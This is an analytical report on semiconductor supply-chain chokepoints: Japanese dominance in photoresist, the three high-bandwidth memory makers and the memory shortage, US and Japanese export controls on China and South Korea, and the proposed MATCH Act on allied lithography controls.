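These are trade estimates, so a difference of five points between them means little. They are good enough for a rough index of concentration, which Akimitsu could not give for photoresist. If three companies of equal size share 85 percent of EUV resists, the index is about 3 × 28.3², or 2,400. At 90 percent it is 2,700, and unequal sizes would raise it. EUV resist is therefore probably less concentrated by company than HBM, which scores 4,174. It is more concentrated by country, since Japan's share alone contributes between 85² and 95², or roughly 7,200 to 9,000, against 6,682 for HBM. A chipmaker could switch from JSR to Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, but it would have very few alternatives if Japan stopped exports.

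Chipmaking depends on photoresists, but the market for them is small. The research firm TECHCET estimated worldwide sales of semiconductor resists at about $3.3 billion in 2025, less than a third of what ASML earned from EUV machines alone. QYResearch puts the average price of EUV resist at about $1,800 a gallon, or 48 cents a millilitre. If a fab uses 2 millilitres per coat and a wafer has 20 EUV layers, the resist costs about $19 a wafer, or $1 for each B200.

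### What keeps customers from switching

Photoresist sells for so little that few new companies try to make it, and those that do take a long time to learn how. The first difficulty is keeping out impurities. For resists with the acid generator built into the polymer, raw-material makers need a separate reaction vessel for each ingredient to prevent cross-contamination. They also have to make many ingredients in small batches under strict conditions. Murashige attributes part of Japan's strength to the trust between resist companies and these lesser-known suppliers.

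A resist also has to suit the fab that uses it. Each new generation of chips takes hundreds of test cycles between the resist maker and the chipmaker, according to Tom's Hardware. Logic, DRAM and flash memory need different recipes, and different layers of one chip can too. *日本壟斷全球90%高端光刻膠市場 為何不敢斷供中國？*, a Chinese commentary in HK01, estimates that Japanese companies have accumulated thousands of recipes proven in production. A rival could copy one product's chemistry and still lack most of the resists a fab buys.

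Developing an EUV resist also requires an EUV machine, which no resist maker can easily afford. In 2023 Japanese companies were flying their samples to Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and imec in Belgium for testing. A Chinese company would have no EUV machine to use at home and probably no access to one abroad, so ASML's monopoly also helps protect the Japanese resist makers.

Once a resist works, the chipmaker has little reason to change it. A new one has to pass months or years of trials, and a bad batch can spoil thousands of wafers before anyone notices. Taiwanese industry sources in UDN's *日本官方傳賣 JSR 股權 業界關注恐牽動半導體光阻液市場版圖* say qualification for 3- and 2-nanometre chips is extremely strict and the cost of switching is very high.

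High-end resists keep for three to six months, according to a TrendForce summary of a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times. Even a large stockpile would therefore protect a fab for no more than half a year if its supply were cut off. In 2021 a temporary interruption at Shin-Etsu reportedly reduced efficiency at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, by around 20 percent.

The resist makers depend on their customers too. A few chipmakers buy most of the advanced grades, and Murashige thought these buyers' bargaining power was growing. He saw a case for mergers among the Japanese resist makers, but he also credited the industry's success to domestic competition, which mergers would reduce.

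### JSR, its owners and its foreign plants

The Japanese state has already tried to organise the industry. Japan Investment Corporation (JIC), a government-backed fund, bought JSR in 2024 for about ¥900 billion and delisted it to lead a consolidation of chip materials, but the consolidation hardly began under JIC. On 9 November 2026 Mitsui Chemicals agreed to buy JSR for ¥1.84 trillion including debt, according to CNA's *Mitsui Chemicals to buy chip materials firm JSR for $11.6 billion*. Mitsui Chemicals' market value was ¥665 billion at the time, and its shares fell 8.5 percent that day.

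JIC still owns JSR. Chemical Processing's *Mitsui Chemicals to Acquire JSR in $11.6B Deal* reports that the sale is expected to close in the second half of fiscal 2027, subject to regulatory approval. The state will keep a financial interest after the sale through the Development Bank of Japan, which is investing ¥200 billion in non-voting shares. Tokyo can restrict JSR's exports without owning it, because export law also covers private companies. State ownership mattered more for preventing foreign buyers from acquiring JSR and its know-how.

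JSR has meanwhile moved into metal-oxide resist, the chemistry most likely to displace its older products. It acquired Inpria in 2021 for $514 million and is preparing to make the resist in Cheongju, South Korea, for Samsung and SK Hynix. In 2025 it settled a patent dispute with Lam, and each company now licenses the other's technology. In February 2026, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo invested in a British start-up developing another kind of EUV resist (Irresistible Materials, 2026). Japanese companies have so far acquired or invested in much of the new chemistry that could have opened the market to foreign firms, with Lam the main exception.

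In April 2026 JSR set up a joint venture in Taiwan, where it plans to open a resist plant near TSMC's fabs as early as 2028. TSMC reportedly asked for the plant because shipping added weeks to every round of testing. Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu already manufacture in Taiwan. These plants protect customers against an earthquake in Japan or a delay at a port, and perhaps also against a Japanese export ban, since Taiwan and South Korea have authority over exports from their own territory. But the plants will probably still need ingredients and new recipes from Japan.

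Japan has been tightening control over transfers of photoresist technology. Under a scheme that began in 2024, companies must report to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) before they transfer certain technologies abroad, even to their own subsidiaries. They must then wait at least 30 days, and METI can require a licence. Huxiu's *日本新增5项对华出口管制，中国产业界这次不怕了* (2026) lists photoresist among the technologies covered. The scheme covers know-how but not ordinary sales.

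### Japan's 2019 controls on South Korea

Japan has used its position in resists against a neighbour once before. In July 2019 METI began to require a separate licence for each shipment of three chemicals to South Korea, instead of bulk licences that covered years of trade. The chemicals were EUV photoresist; hydrogen fluoride, which fabs use to etch and clean wafers; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible displays. METI could take up to 90 days to review each application.

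South Korea's Supreme Court had recently ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labour before 1945, and Seoul saw the controls as retaliation. Tokyo called them an internal review of its export rules. The Associated Press' *Japan says it won’t talk or retract export rules on S. Korea* (2019) reported that Japan would neither withdraw the controls nor negotiate.

No Korean chip factory is known to have stopped production. METI approved the first resist shipments in August 2019, and Samsung reportedly also bought EUV resist from a Belgian plant partly owned by JSR. The rules did not cover the older resists that memory production relied on, and Samsung had only just begun to use EUV. The episode is therefore better evidence of how companies respond to the threat of a cutoff than of what a cutoff would do.

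South Korea's government responded quickly by funding local development, and Korean companies learned to purify hydrogen fluoride to the grade that fabs require. According to Korean trade figures, Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42 percent in 2018 to 8 percent in 2022, while its share of photoresist imports fell only from about 93 percent to 77 percent.

Resist suppliers seem harder to replace than hydrogen fluoride suppliers because a resist has to match one fab's process layer by layer. Hydrogen fluoride is a standard chemical, so a fab can buy it with modest testing from any supplier that makes it pure enough. Dongjin Semichem became a supplier of advanced DUV resists to Samsung and is working on EUV grades, but Digital Today reports that Korean dependence on Japan rises again with each more advanced process. Some of the new capacity in South Korea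 is also Japanese, including a ¥20 billion resist plant that Tokyo Ohka Kogyo plans for 2030.

Japan lifted the controls in March 2023, when its relations with South Korea improved. By then Japanese hydrogen fluoride makers had lost customers they may never win back, while Japanese photoresist makers had kept most of their customers. The United States, an ally of both countries, had no part in the decision to impose the controls.

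### The reported curbs on sales to China

Relations between Japan and China worsened in November 2025, after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi suggested that Japan's military might intervene if China used force against Taiwan. Around 18 November, claims spread on Chinese social media that Canon, Nikon and Mitsubishi Chemical had suspended photoresist shipments to China. Asia Times called the claims unverified. They were also odd, because Canon and Nikon make lithography machines and Mitsubishi Chemical supplies a raw material for resists.

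Some outlets treated the halt as real. *"The Worst-Case Scenario China Feared"... Japan Halts Photoresist Shipments*, a South Korean report in Asia Business Daily, said industry insiders regarded it as settled. Commercial Times reported, more plausibly, that Shin-Etsu and Tokyo Ohka Kogyo had paused some shipments of ArF resists, which are made for 193-nanometre light, to certain Chinese fabs. Its industry sources offered an innocent explanation for the rumours: Shin-Etsu was short of capacity for KrF resists, an older type for 248-nanometre light, and had limited sales to smaller Chinese customers.

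In early December Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said that as far as he knew there had been no such change in Japan's trade controls, according to a Reuters report that Liberty Times cites. His denial covered only government policy, so a company could still have cut back sales on its own.

A bigger rumour spread in the summer of 2026. According to this one, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, JSR, Shin-Etsu and Fujifilm had all stopped taking Chinese orders for ArF and EUV resists and had withdrawn their engineers. Imports from Japan had supposedly fallen 95 percent, to 111 tonnes in the first quarter. The commentary in HK01 checked this against Chinese customs figures:

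| Month, 2026 | Photoresist imports from Japan (tonnes) |
| --- | --- |
| January | 1,622 |
| February | 1,495 |
| March | 1,958 |
| April | 1,910 |
| May | 1,939 |

Imports totalled 8,924 tonnes and showed no sign of a collapse, which rules out a general halt, at least up to May. A narrower halt remains possible because the customs category doesn't separate ArF and EUV resists from cheaper grades. Imports rose by 463 tonnes between February and March alone, and a swing of that size could hide the loss of a small but vital product.

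ArF resist matters more to China than EUV resist, although Japan's share is largest in EUV. Chinese fabs have no EUV machines in production, so they need hardly any EUV resist. They make their most advanced chips by multiple patterning on immersion DUV machines, which use ArF resist, and each additional exposure needs another coat. Commercial Times describes China as almost entirely dependent on Japan for ArF resist. Chinese resist makers have made more progress with the older grades, and South Korea offers some alternative supply, though a fab would still have to qualify it.

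Japan has tightened its chip export controls several times since July 2023 without banning resist sales, and no official restriction on sales to China is publicly known. Individual companies may have rationed or delayed some orders, but nobody has shown that the government told them to.

Japan's government has good reasons to let companies keep selling resists to China. China accounted for about 28 percent of world demand for resists in 2024, and the companies need the revenue from sales there to pay for research. Murashige argued in 2023 that they should continue to earn money from mid-range resists in China while keeping their best technology at home, because a cutoff would push Chinese companies to build their own supply chain. METI's reporting scheme is consistent with that advice.

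A ban would still be a powerful threat, and analysts in Japan and Hong Kong have discussed it as a possible response to Chinese pressure. Washington could ask for one, but Tokyo would decide, and Japanese companies would be exposed to Chinese retaliation. That retaliation could resemble the deposits of up to 99.2 percent that China began to demand in September 2026 on imports of dichlorosilane, another chipmaking chemical, from Shin-Etsu and other Japanese suppliers (Fortune, 2026).

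## High-bandwidth memory and its three main makers

HBM accounts for far more of an accelerator's cost than photoresist does, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Since the end of 2024, companies have needed a US licence to sell HBM to China, even if they make it in South Korea.

### Why AI models wait on memory

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights, the numbers set in training, out of memory. Take a simple model with 70 billion weights of one byte each, running on a single B200, which can read about 8 terabytes a second:

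70 GB / 8,000 GB/s ≈ 8.8 milliseconds per token

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 140 billion operations, and the B200 can do roughly 4.5 quadrillion a second at this precision:

140 billion / 4.5 quadrillion ≈ 0.03 milliseconds

With one user, the processor would sit idle more than 99 percent of the time. Operators therefore serve many users at once, because one reading of the weights can do for all of them. With these numbers it takes nearly 300 users to keep the processor busy. But the accelerator also has to store and reread a record of each user's conversation, which takes up both space and bandwidth. (Training depends less on bandwidth, since the processor uses each weight for many examples at a time.)

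The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, when processor speeds were rising much faster than memory speeds, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026). The chip designer AMD and SK Hynix developed HBM in response. It first appeared in a graphics card for video games in 2015, and Nvidia put it in a data-centre chip a year later. Every major designer of AI chips now uses it, including Huawei.

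### How HBM works

An HBM stack begins as DRAM dies on a wafer. The maker etches thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, which carry signals vertically through each die. It then grinds down the back of the wafer until the wafer is a few tens of micrometres thick, thinner than a sheet of paper, and the vias connect its two faces.

Next the maker stacks the dies, usually eight or twelve, and joins each to the one below with tiny bumps of solder. A base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the processor. For HBM4, the newest generation, SK Hynix has TSMC make the base die, while Samsung makes its own. Finally, a packaging plant places the finished stack beside the accelerator's logic die and connects the two through silicon. A B200 has two large logic dies and 64 DRAM dies, in eight stacks of eight.

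Ordinary memory sits on a separate module and reaches the processor through a circuit board, which has room for only a modest number of wires. Wiring in silicon is much finer, so HBM can have many more connections over a much shorter distance. The bandwidth is simple to calculate, with a division by eight to turn bits into bytes:

bandwidth (GB/s) = data connections × gigabits per second on each / 8

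| Memory | Data connections | Gigabits per second on each | Bandwidth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary DDR5 module | 64 | 6.4 | 51 GB/s |
| HBM3E stack, as in the B200 | 1,024 | 8 | 1,024 GB/s |
| HBM4 stack, at the standard's rate | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 GB/s |

HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, gets its advantage over the ordinary module almost entirely from its number of connections. HBM4 doubles that number, so twice as many signals must arrive in sync, though JEDEC, the industry's standards body, called HBM4 an evolutionary step in an announcement carried by Semiconductor Digest. Makers also run HBM4 faster than the standard requires. At 10 gigabits per second per connection, a stack delivers 2,560 gigabytes per second.

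### The order of the makers in 2026

SK Hynix led the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung led in DRAM as a whole. The table gives Counterpoint Research's figures for revenue share. Counterpoint's third-quarter DRAM figures come from The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

| Maker | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 |
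| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Hynix | 50% | 25% | 29% |
| Samsung | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Micron | 18% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | not listed | 10% | 9% |

CXMT is a substantial maker of ordinary DRAM, but its HBM was still several years behind in early 2026.

At the start of 2026, SK Hynix looked likely to keep its HBM lead. In its outlook for the year, the company cited a forecast by the bank UBS that SK Hynix would supply about 70 percent of the HBM4 for Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the B200 generation. That forecast depended on qualification, the months of testing in which a customer checks that a supplier's stacks work with its own processor and package.

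TrendForce reported in June that Samsung had been the first to complete HBM4 validation and had secured a place on Rubin, while SK Hynix had trouble synchronising signals across the interface. SK Hynix's mass production of HBM4 slipped to the third quarter. Micron was still making mostly HBM3E, so the new generation hardly affected it.

Samsung's share of HBM revenue rose from 21 to 33 percent between the first and second quarters. HBM4 can explain only part of that rise, because most HBM revenue in the second quarter still came from HBM3E, according to Counterpoint. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter HBM sales of $8.7 billion at Samsung and $7.6 billion at SK Hynix, as reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026). That would put Samsung ahead for the first time in the AI boom. But the estimate is indirect, because Bernstein worked from export statistics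 for the Korean provinces where each company makes or packages HBM, and an error could reverse the small gap.

UBS expects Samsung to have 41 percent of HBM by storage capacity in 2027 and SK Hynix to have 39 percent. Together, the two Korean companies had 83 percent of HBM revenue in the second quarter, up from 79 percent at the end of 2025.

### What limits supply

HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for the same wafers. Micron has said that HBM3E takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The vias take up room on each die, and stacking ruins some dies that worked on their own. A maker that moves a line to HBM therefore produces about three fewer gigabytes of ordinary memory for each gigabyte of HBM it makes.

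Taller stacks hold more data but fail more often. Suppose that adding a die succeeds 98 percent of the time, and that one failure spoils the stack. Then 85 percent of eight-die stacks work (0.98⁸), compared with 78 percent of twelve-die stacks and 72 percent of sixteen-die stacks. The 98 percent is illustrative, since makers keep their real yields secret, and they also build in spare connections that rescue some stacks. Each failed stack also wastes the good dies in it.

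A company that has the wafers and machines to make HBM may still not use them for it while its chips await qualification. When its HBM4 was late, SK Hynix switched some lines to ordinary DRAM for servers and phones. Samsung could not immediately make up the difference because it first had to expand its own HBM4 production.

Making more memory of any kind requires new fabs, which take years to build. SK Hynix is adding a fab called M15X at Cheongju in South Korea. It has also broken ground on an HBM packaging plant in Indiana, which will need DRAM dies made elsewhere.

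### The memory shortage

AI Frontiers cites an estimate that DRAM prices rose by 50 percent in the last quarter of 2025, largely because makers were moving production to HBM. The shortage then got much worse. Counterpoint put DRAM revenue at about $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 369 percent more than a year earlier (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*). The amount of memory shipped rose by only about 4 percent. Counterpoint analyst Choi Jeong-gu said buyers now care more about securing supply than about negotiating the price.

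These prices have changed the makers' incentive to produce HBM. The average price of DRAM reached $1.90 a gigabit, or about $15 a gigabyte, the price Epoch AI assumed for the HBM in a B200. If HBM still sold for that, a wafer of ordinary DRAM would bring in about three times as much as a wafer of HBM. Bernstein and TrendForce estimates put HBM at only about an eighth of Samsung's and SK Hynix's combined DRAM revenue in the third quarter. AI companies therefore have to outbid the buyers of ordinary memory to keep wafers in HBM production, and some of those buyers are the same cloud companies, which need ordinary memory for their servers.

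According to *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026), TrendForce expected prices to rise more slowly in the fourth quarter, by 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM under contract and 15 to 20 percent with HBM included. The higher figure suggests HBM prices are catching up. Long-term contracts cap the price of about half the memory customers buy, and makers of phones and PCs can't absorb much higher prices.

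A shortage can continue even as price rises slow, and forecasters have predicted this one poorly. Bank of America expected DRAM revenue to grow by 51 percent in 2026, but by the third quarter it was growing at seven times that rate. SK Hynix's outlook mentioned analysts who thought HBM prices might fall after 2026 as competition and capacity increased. That could still happen, but American cloud companies have since negotiated multi-year supply contracts, so they evidently aren't counting on cheap memory soon. The shortage is also helping to pay for China's effort to catch up. CXMT reported a gross margin of almost 90 percent for the third quarter.

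### The US control of December 2024

Chinese companies can design an AI accelerator and have a Chinese fab make the logic die, but they also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory makers produce HBM separately, so a government can cut off the supply without restricting the processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, did this on 2 December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It argued that advanced AI models need the capacity and bandwidth of HBM, and that such models could help with weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

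The rule covers HBM with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* sets out. The density is the stack's bandwidth divided by its area. An HBM3E stack like those in the B200 measures about 11 by 11 millimetres:

1,024 / 121 ≈ 8.5 GB/s per mm²

This is more than four times the limit. Even early HBM2, which went into production in 2016, exceeds it at about 2.8 (256 gigabytes a second over some 92 square millimetres). The control therefore covers several generations of HBM, including any that a designer would want for a new accelerator.

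Samsung and SK Hynix make HBM in South Korea, but they use American tools and software. The United States claims authority over their HBM through a version of the Foreign Direct Product Rule written for advanced computing. *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024), by the law firm Covington, explains that HBM from outside the United States falls under American export law if it meets that rule's conditions on the product and its destination. A Korean company then needs a licence from Washington to ship it from Korea to China.

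The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* provides a narrow exemption for older HBM with a density below 3.3. A supplier based in the United States or certain friendly countries can ship these stacks without an individual licence if the chip's designer buys them directly and they go straight to the packaging plant. The finished chip must stay below the performance limits for AI chips, and the supplier cannot sell to distributors. For some packaging plants, the supplier must also check that the number of stacks returned inside finished chips matches the number it sent. If the counts differ by more than 1 percent, it must resolve the discrepancy before shipping more.

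### Stockpiles and gaps

Companies had until 31 December 2024 to comply with the HBM control. In the month before that date, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought 7 million Samsung HBM stacks, worth more than $1 billion. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu had already bought 6 million during the nine months when the US government was signalling that a control was coming. At eight stacks per chip, these 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators, so Huawei could keep building accelerators long after the cutoff.

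The control did reduce sales. LaPedus reported that Counterpoint blamed Samsung's weak HBM business in the first half of 2025 on restricted exports to China. At the time, Samsung had few other customers for the stacks it could no longer sell there. HBM is now in short supply, so losing a Chinese order costs a Korean maker much less.

The rule covered loose stacks but not HBM already inside a chip that was legal to export. In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly attached Samsung HBM loosely to very simple processors so that Chinese buyers could remove it. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks this trade has stopped, because the companies' revenue has returned to normal. Its evidence is indirect, and HBM is still small, valuable and easy to hide.

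AI Frontiers also points to gaps in the controls on tools for making HBM. The United States left the Netherlands and Japan to set their own rules for their toolmakers, and Chinese memory companies could still buy older immersion machines. The rule didn't cover equipment for hybrid bonding, which joins dies without solder bumps and will probably matter for taller stacks. Commerce also kept CXMT off the Entity List. AI Frontiers attributes this to Japanese lobbying for Tokyo Electron, which earned 45 percent of its revenue in China.

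The US government has opened a much larger legal route. Commerce approved the export of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. The approvals included Nvidia's H200, which has six stacks of HBM3E. If all the chips were H200s, they would contain about 5.3 million stacks, and HBM3E is a better generation than most of Huawei's stockpile. Nobody outside the government and the companies seems to know how many of the chips reached China.

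One rationale for selling China finished chips but not standalone high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is that H200s give the Chinese companies that buy them computing power without helping Huawei make a rival chip. AI Frontiers supports strong HBM controls partly for this reason. Selling the chips but not the memory makes sense if the aim is to hold back China's chip industry, but much less sense if it is to deny China the means to train large models.

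In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its rules on foreign fabs that make chips for Chinese designers and on Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. The new data-centre control doesn't cover standalone HBM stacks (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). This omission is unlikely to matter much, since data centres buy finished chips and the 2024 control still covers the stacks.

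### Three sellers, and two with factories in China

Washington has direct authority over Micron but not over ASML. However, HBM is so scarce that Micron could not replace the Korean companies for American buyers. Competition among the three makers still protects customers when one has problems, as SK Hynix did in 2026, whereas ASML's customers have no other supplier.

HBM is also harder to police than EUV machines, which are too big to hide and need ASML's engineers for years after the sale. Chinese companies bought millions of HBM stacks in a single month, and a stack needs nothing more from its maker once it is in a working chip. A ban on HBM sales can stop future deliveries, but it can't disable stacks that buyers already have.

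The Korean makers are also exposed to Washington through their factories in China. Samsung makes NAND flash, the memory that keeps data without power, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes NAND in Dalian and ordinary DRAM in Wuxi. None of these plants makes HBM, but they are important to both companies. Xi'an produces about 40 percent of Samsung's NAND, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*.

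The plants use American tools, and many of their products count as advanced under US rules. The law firm Holland & Knight (2024) lists NAND with 128 or more layers among the chips covered, and the plants in Xi'an and Dalian both make NAND with around 200. When the United States first restricted tools for advanced fabs in China in October 2022, it gave the Korean companies a waiver. In 2023 it broadened a standing permission called Validated End User status, letting them import American equipment without separate licences.

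The Trump administration withdrew that permission at the end of 2025, calling it a "Biden-era loophole". The companies now need an annual licence, with limits on the quantity of equipment (Nam, 2026, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*). Commerce said in August 2025 that it would let the plants keep operating but did not intend to license expansions or technology upgrades.

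The companies are upgrading anyway, in consultation with the US government. Samsung is converting its Xi'an plant to 286-layer NAND and aims to process 40,000 wafers a month by December 2027, according to people familiar with the plan. Samsung says the work complies with US rules and adds no capacity. Reuters could not establish which of the necessary tools the US government had licensed.

SK Hynix's American subsidiary, Solidigm, wants to fill empty space at Dalian with new tools and has made a planned US factory conditional on permission to do so, according to the Reuters report in The Standard, *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*. The plan is for two NAND plants in Marcy, New York, costing about $45 billion. SK Hynix argues that new tools would not expand Dalian because it built the cleanroom there in 2023. Commerce officials consider extra output an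 expansion regardless of the cleanroom's age.

Commerce had neither approved nor formally refused the request by early November 2026, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions*. SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 licence for the equipment that keeps Dalian running, and the current licence had less than two months left. The company would also need a waiver from the Treasury, which was waiting for Commerce to act.

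Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington is burdening the companies whose investment and cooperation it needs. The dispute over Dalian supports this argument, but it also shows that each side depends on the other, because SK Hynix wants American tools and the administration wants factories in New York.

The licences may also push the Korean companies towards Chinese suppliers. Samsung and SK Hynix have been quietly testing Chinese chipmaking tools in case Washington further restricts exports and repairs, according to the Thai news outlet bangkokbiznews (2026). The Chinese tools cost 20 to 30 percent less than Western ones.

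## The American case for tighter controls and the MATCH Act

The US limits on Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants in China apply to American tools. A bipartisan group in Congress wants the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own toolmakers just as tightly, and wants Washington to step in if they don't. Its bill is the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act.

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, introduced the MATCH Act in the House on 2 April 2026. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, is a cosponsor. Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, lead the Senate version, and Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has cosponsored it.

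### From military power to lithography

The sponsors start from the claim that AI is "transforming military affairs and the balance of power", a phrase that appears in both the House and Senate bills. They offer little argument for it, but their opponents mostly attack later steps in the argument.

The argument also depends on China being unable to make advanced AI chips without foreign machines. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast says China can't make its own chips without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. His claim is too strong for chips in general, but it is close to the truth for AI accelerators. SMIC makes Huawei's Ascend processors on immersion DUV machines, nearly all of which come from ASML.

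An older analysis by SemiAnalysis explains why a ban on EUV machines alone leaves China a way forward. The tightest wiring in TSMC's 5-nanometre generation repeats every 28 nanometres. With quadruple patterning, the machine itself only has to print lines four times as far apart, at 112 nanometres, which is a half-pitch of 56. Rearranging the Rayleigh formula gives the k₁ that an immersion machine would need:

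k₁ = 56 × 1.35 / 193 ≈ 0.39

A fab can work at 0.3, so 0.39 is easily achievable. SemiAnalysis thought a state could bear the extra cost, and concluded that keeping China from making 5-nanometre chips requires blocking immersion machines too.

### The gaps that supporters want to close

Dutch rules already partly cover immersion machines. The Netherlands has kept EUV machines from China since 2019 and restricted the best DUV models in 2023. According to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*, immersion machines have needed a Dutch licence since September 2024. The supporters therefore complain more that the Dutch government has let too many sales through than that it lacks the power to stop them.

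Their best evidence comes from an investigation by Moolenaar's committee. It found that ASML sent 70 percent of its immersion systems to China in 2024, up from 26 percent in 2022, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025). Most of 2024 came before the wider licence requirement, so the figure is weak evidence of how strictly the Dutch have applied it. But Chinese companies kept buying DUV machines into early 2026.

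Controlling individual fabs leaves another gap. The same immersion machine can print chips for cars or, with multiple patterning, for AI, so a Chinese company can order one for an older plant and later move it to an advanced line. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that lawmakers want controls to apply to companies and their affiliates for this reason. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, a government-technology outlet, Baumgartner calls such gaps "back doors". A countrywide ban would remove the need to guess where a machine will end up, but it would also stop sales to fabs that make only ordinary chips.

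Supporters also argue that when allies don't share a limit, the sale just moves to another country. Moolenaar's committee found that ASML and Tokyo Electron substantially increased their sales to restricted Chinese companies while Washington tightened its rules on American toolmakers. In Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar, Huizenga offer bill to protect America's chip making leadership*, Moolenaar says the bill would create a level playing field and keep chipmaking growth and jobs in the United States and allied countries.

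This argument fits Tokyo Electron better than ASML. Tokyo Electron competes with Lam Research and Applied Materials in etching and deposition, so a Chinese fab that can't buy an American tool may buy a Japanese one. No American company makes lithography machines for advanced chips, so ASML's extra sales didn't come at an American rival's expense. Lithography controls need allied support because a ban covering only American machines would have no effect.

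Moolenaar has also appealed to Dutch self-interest. In IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), he argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market. Opponents expect a cutoff to make this happen sooner. The two sides disagree mainly about how hard China would try to replace ASML if sales continued.

Commerce could tighten many of these controls without a new law. But ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the Biden administration updated the chip controls yearly, while the Trump administration had not substantially updated them since December 2024 and had considered relaxing some. A statute would force the administration to act and would bind the next one.

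### What the bill would do

The original U.S. House text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) restricts certain tools anywhere in China and almost everything at certain plants.

The countrywide ban is a licence requirement with a policy of refusal. It covers all immersion DUV machines, however precise, and the tools for making through-silicon vias, the vertical connections in HBM. It also covers tools for depositing cobalt and for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep, narrow holes at very low temperatures and is useful for making NAND flash. Existing fabs owned by companies from outside China are exempt, so Samsung could still equip its fab in Xi'an and SK Hynix its fabs in Dalian and Wuxi, although both companies would still be subject to their annual American licences.

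Other tools join the list if no Chinese company makes them in high volume with capabilities comparable to the market leader's. Under the Senate companion bill, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), output counts as high volume only if it covers 75 percent of demand from China and the other countries of concern. A tool counts as comparable only if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's. A Chinese machine that only Chinese fabs would accept would fail that second test, and the control would stay in place.

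The plant-based restrictions would apply to every advanced Chinese-owned fab and to every plant, old or new, owned by five companies: SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. They would also apply to Chinese toolmakers and to companies with joint ventures or technology agreements with any of these. The bill would require licences to supply such plants with equipment, parts and repairs, again with a policy of refusal.

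Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. In the original House version, the steps after the bill becomes law are:

- American officials immediately begin talks with the allies that make the equipment;
- within 60 days, they give Congress a list of the equipment and plants;
- within 90 days, they brief Congress on the talks;
- within 150 days, they either certify that every ally has matched the controls or name those that have not.

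Officials could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete, verifiable steps towards matching the controls. If the ally still refused, Washington would have to claim authority over the ally's machines, either directly or by restricting the use of American parts inside them. Any American content would be enough, as would a chip designed or made with American technology. An ally could get the American controls lifted by adopting its own, but the United States would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the ally had materially weakened its rules.

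The Senate version gives the administration more discretion. Before imposing controls on an ally's exports, officials would have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that further delay would materially harm national security. The House version would impose the controls by default unless officials could certify that every ally had complied.

At the committee meeting on 22 April, Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). The table compares it with the two original bills.

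| Provision | House, 2 April | Senate, 13 April | House substitute, 22 April |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong | the same five | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC |
| Cryogenic etching tools by name | yes | yes | no |
| Licences to sell | policy of denial | policy of denial | presumption of denial |
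| Licences to service | policy of denial | policy of denial | no stated policy |
| Expiry | after five years | none | after five years |

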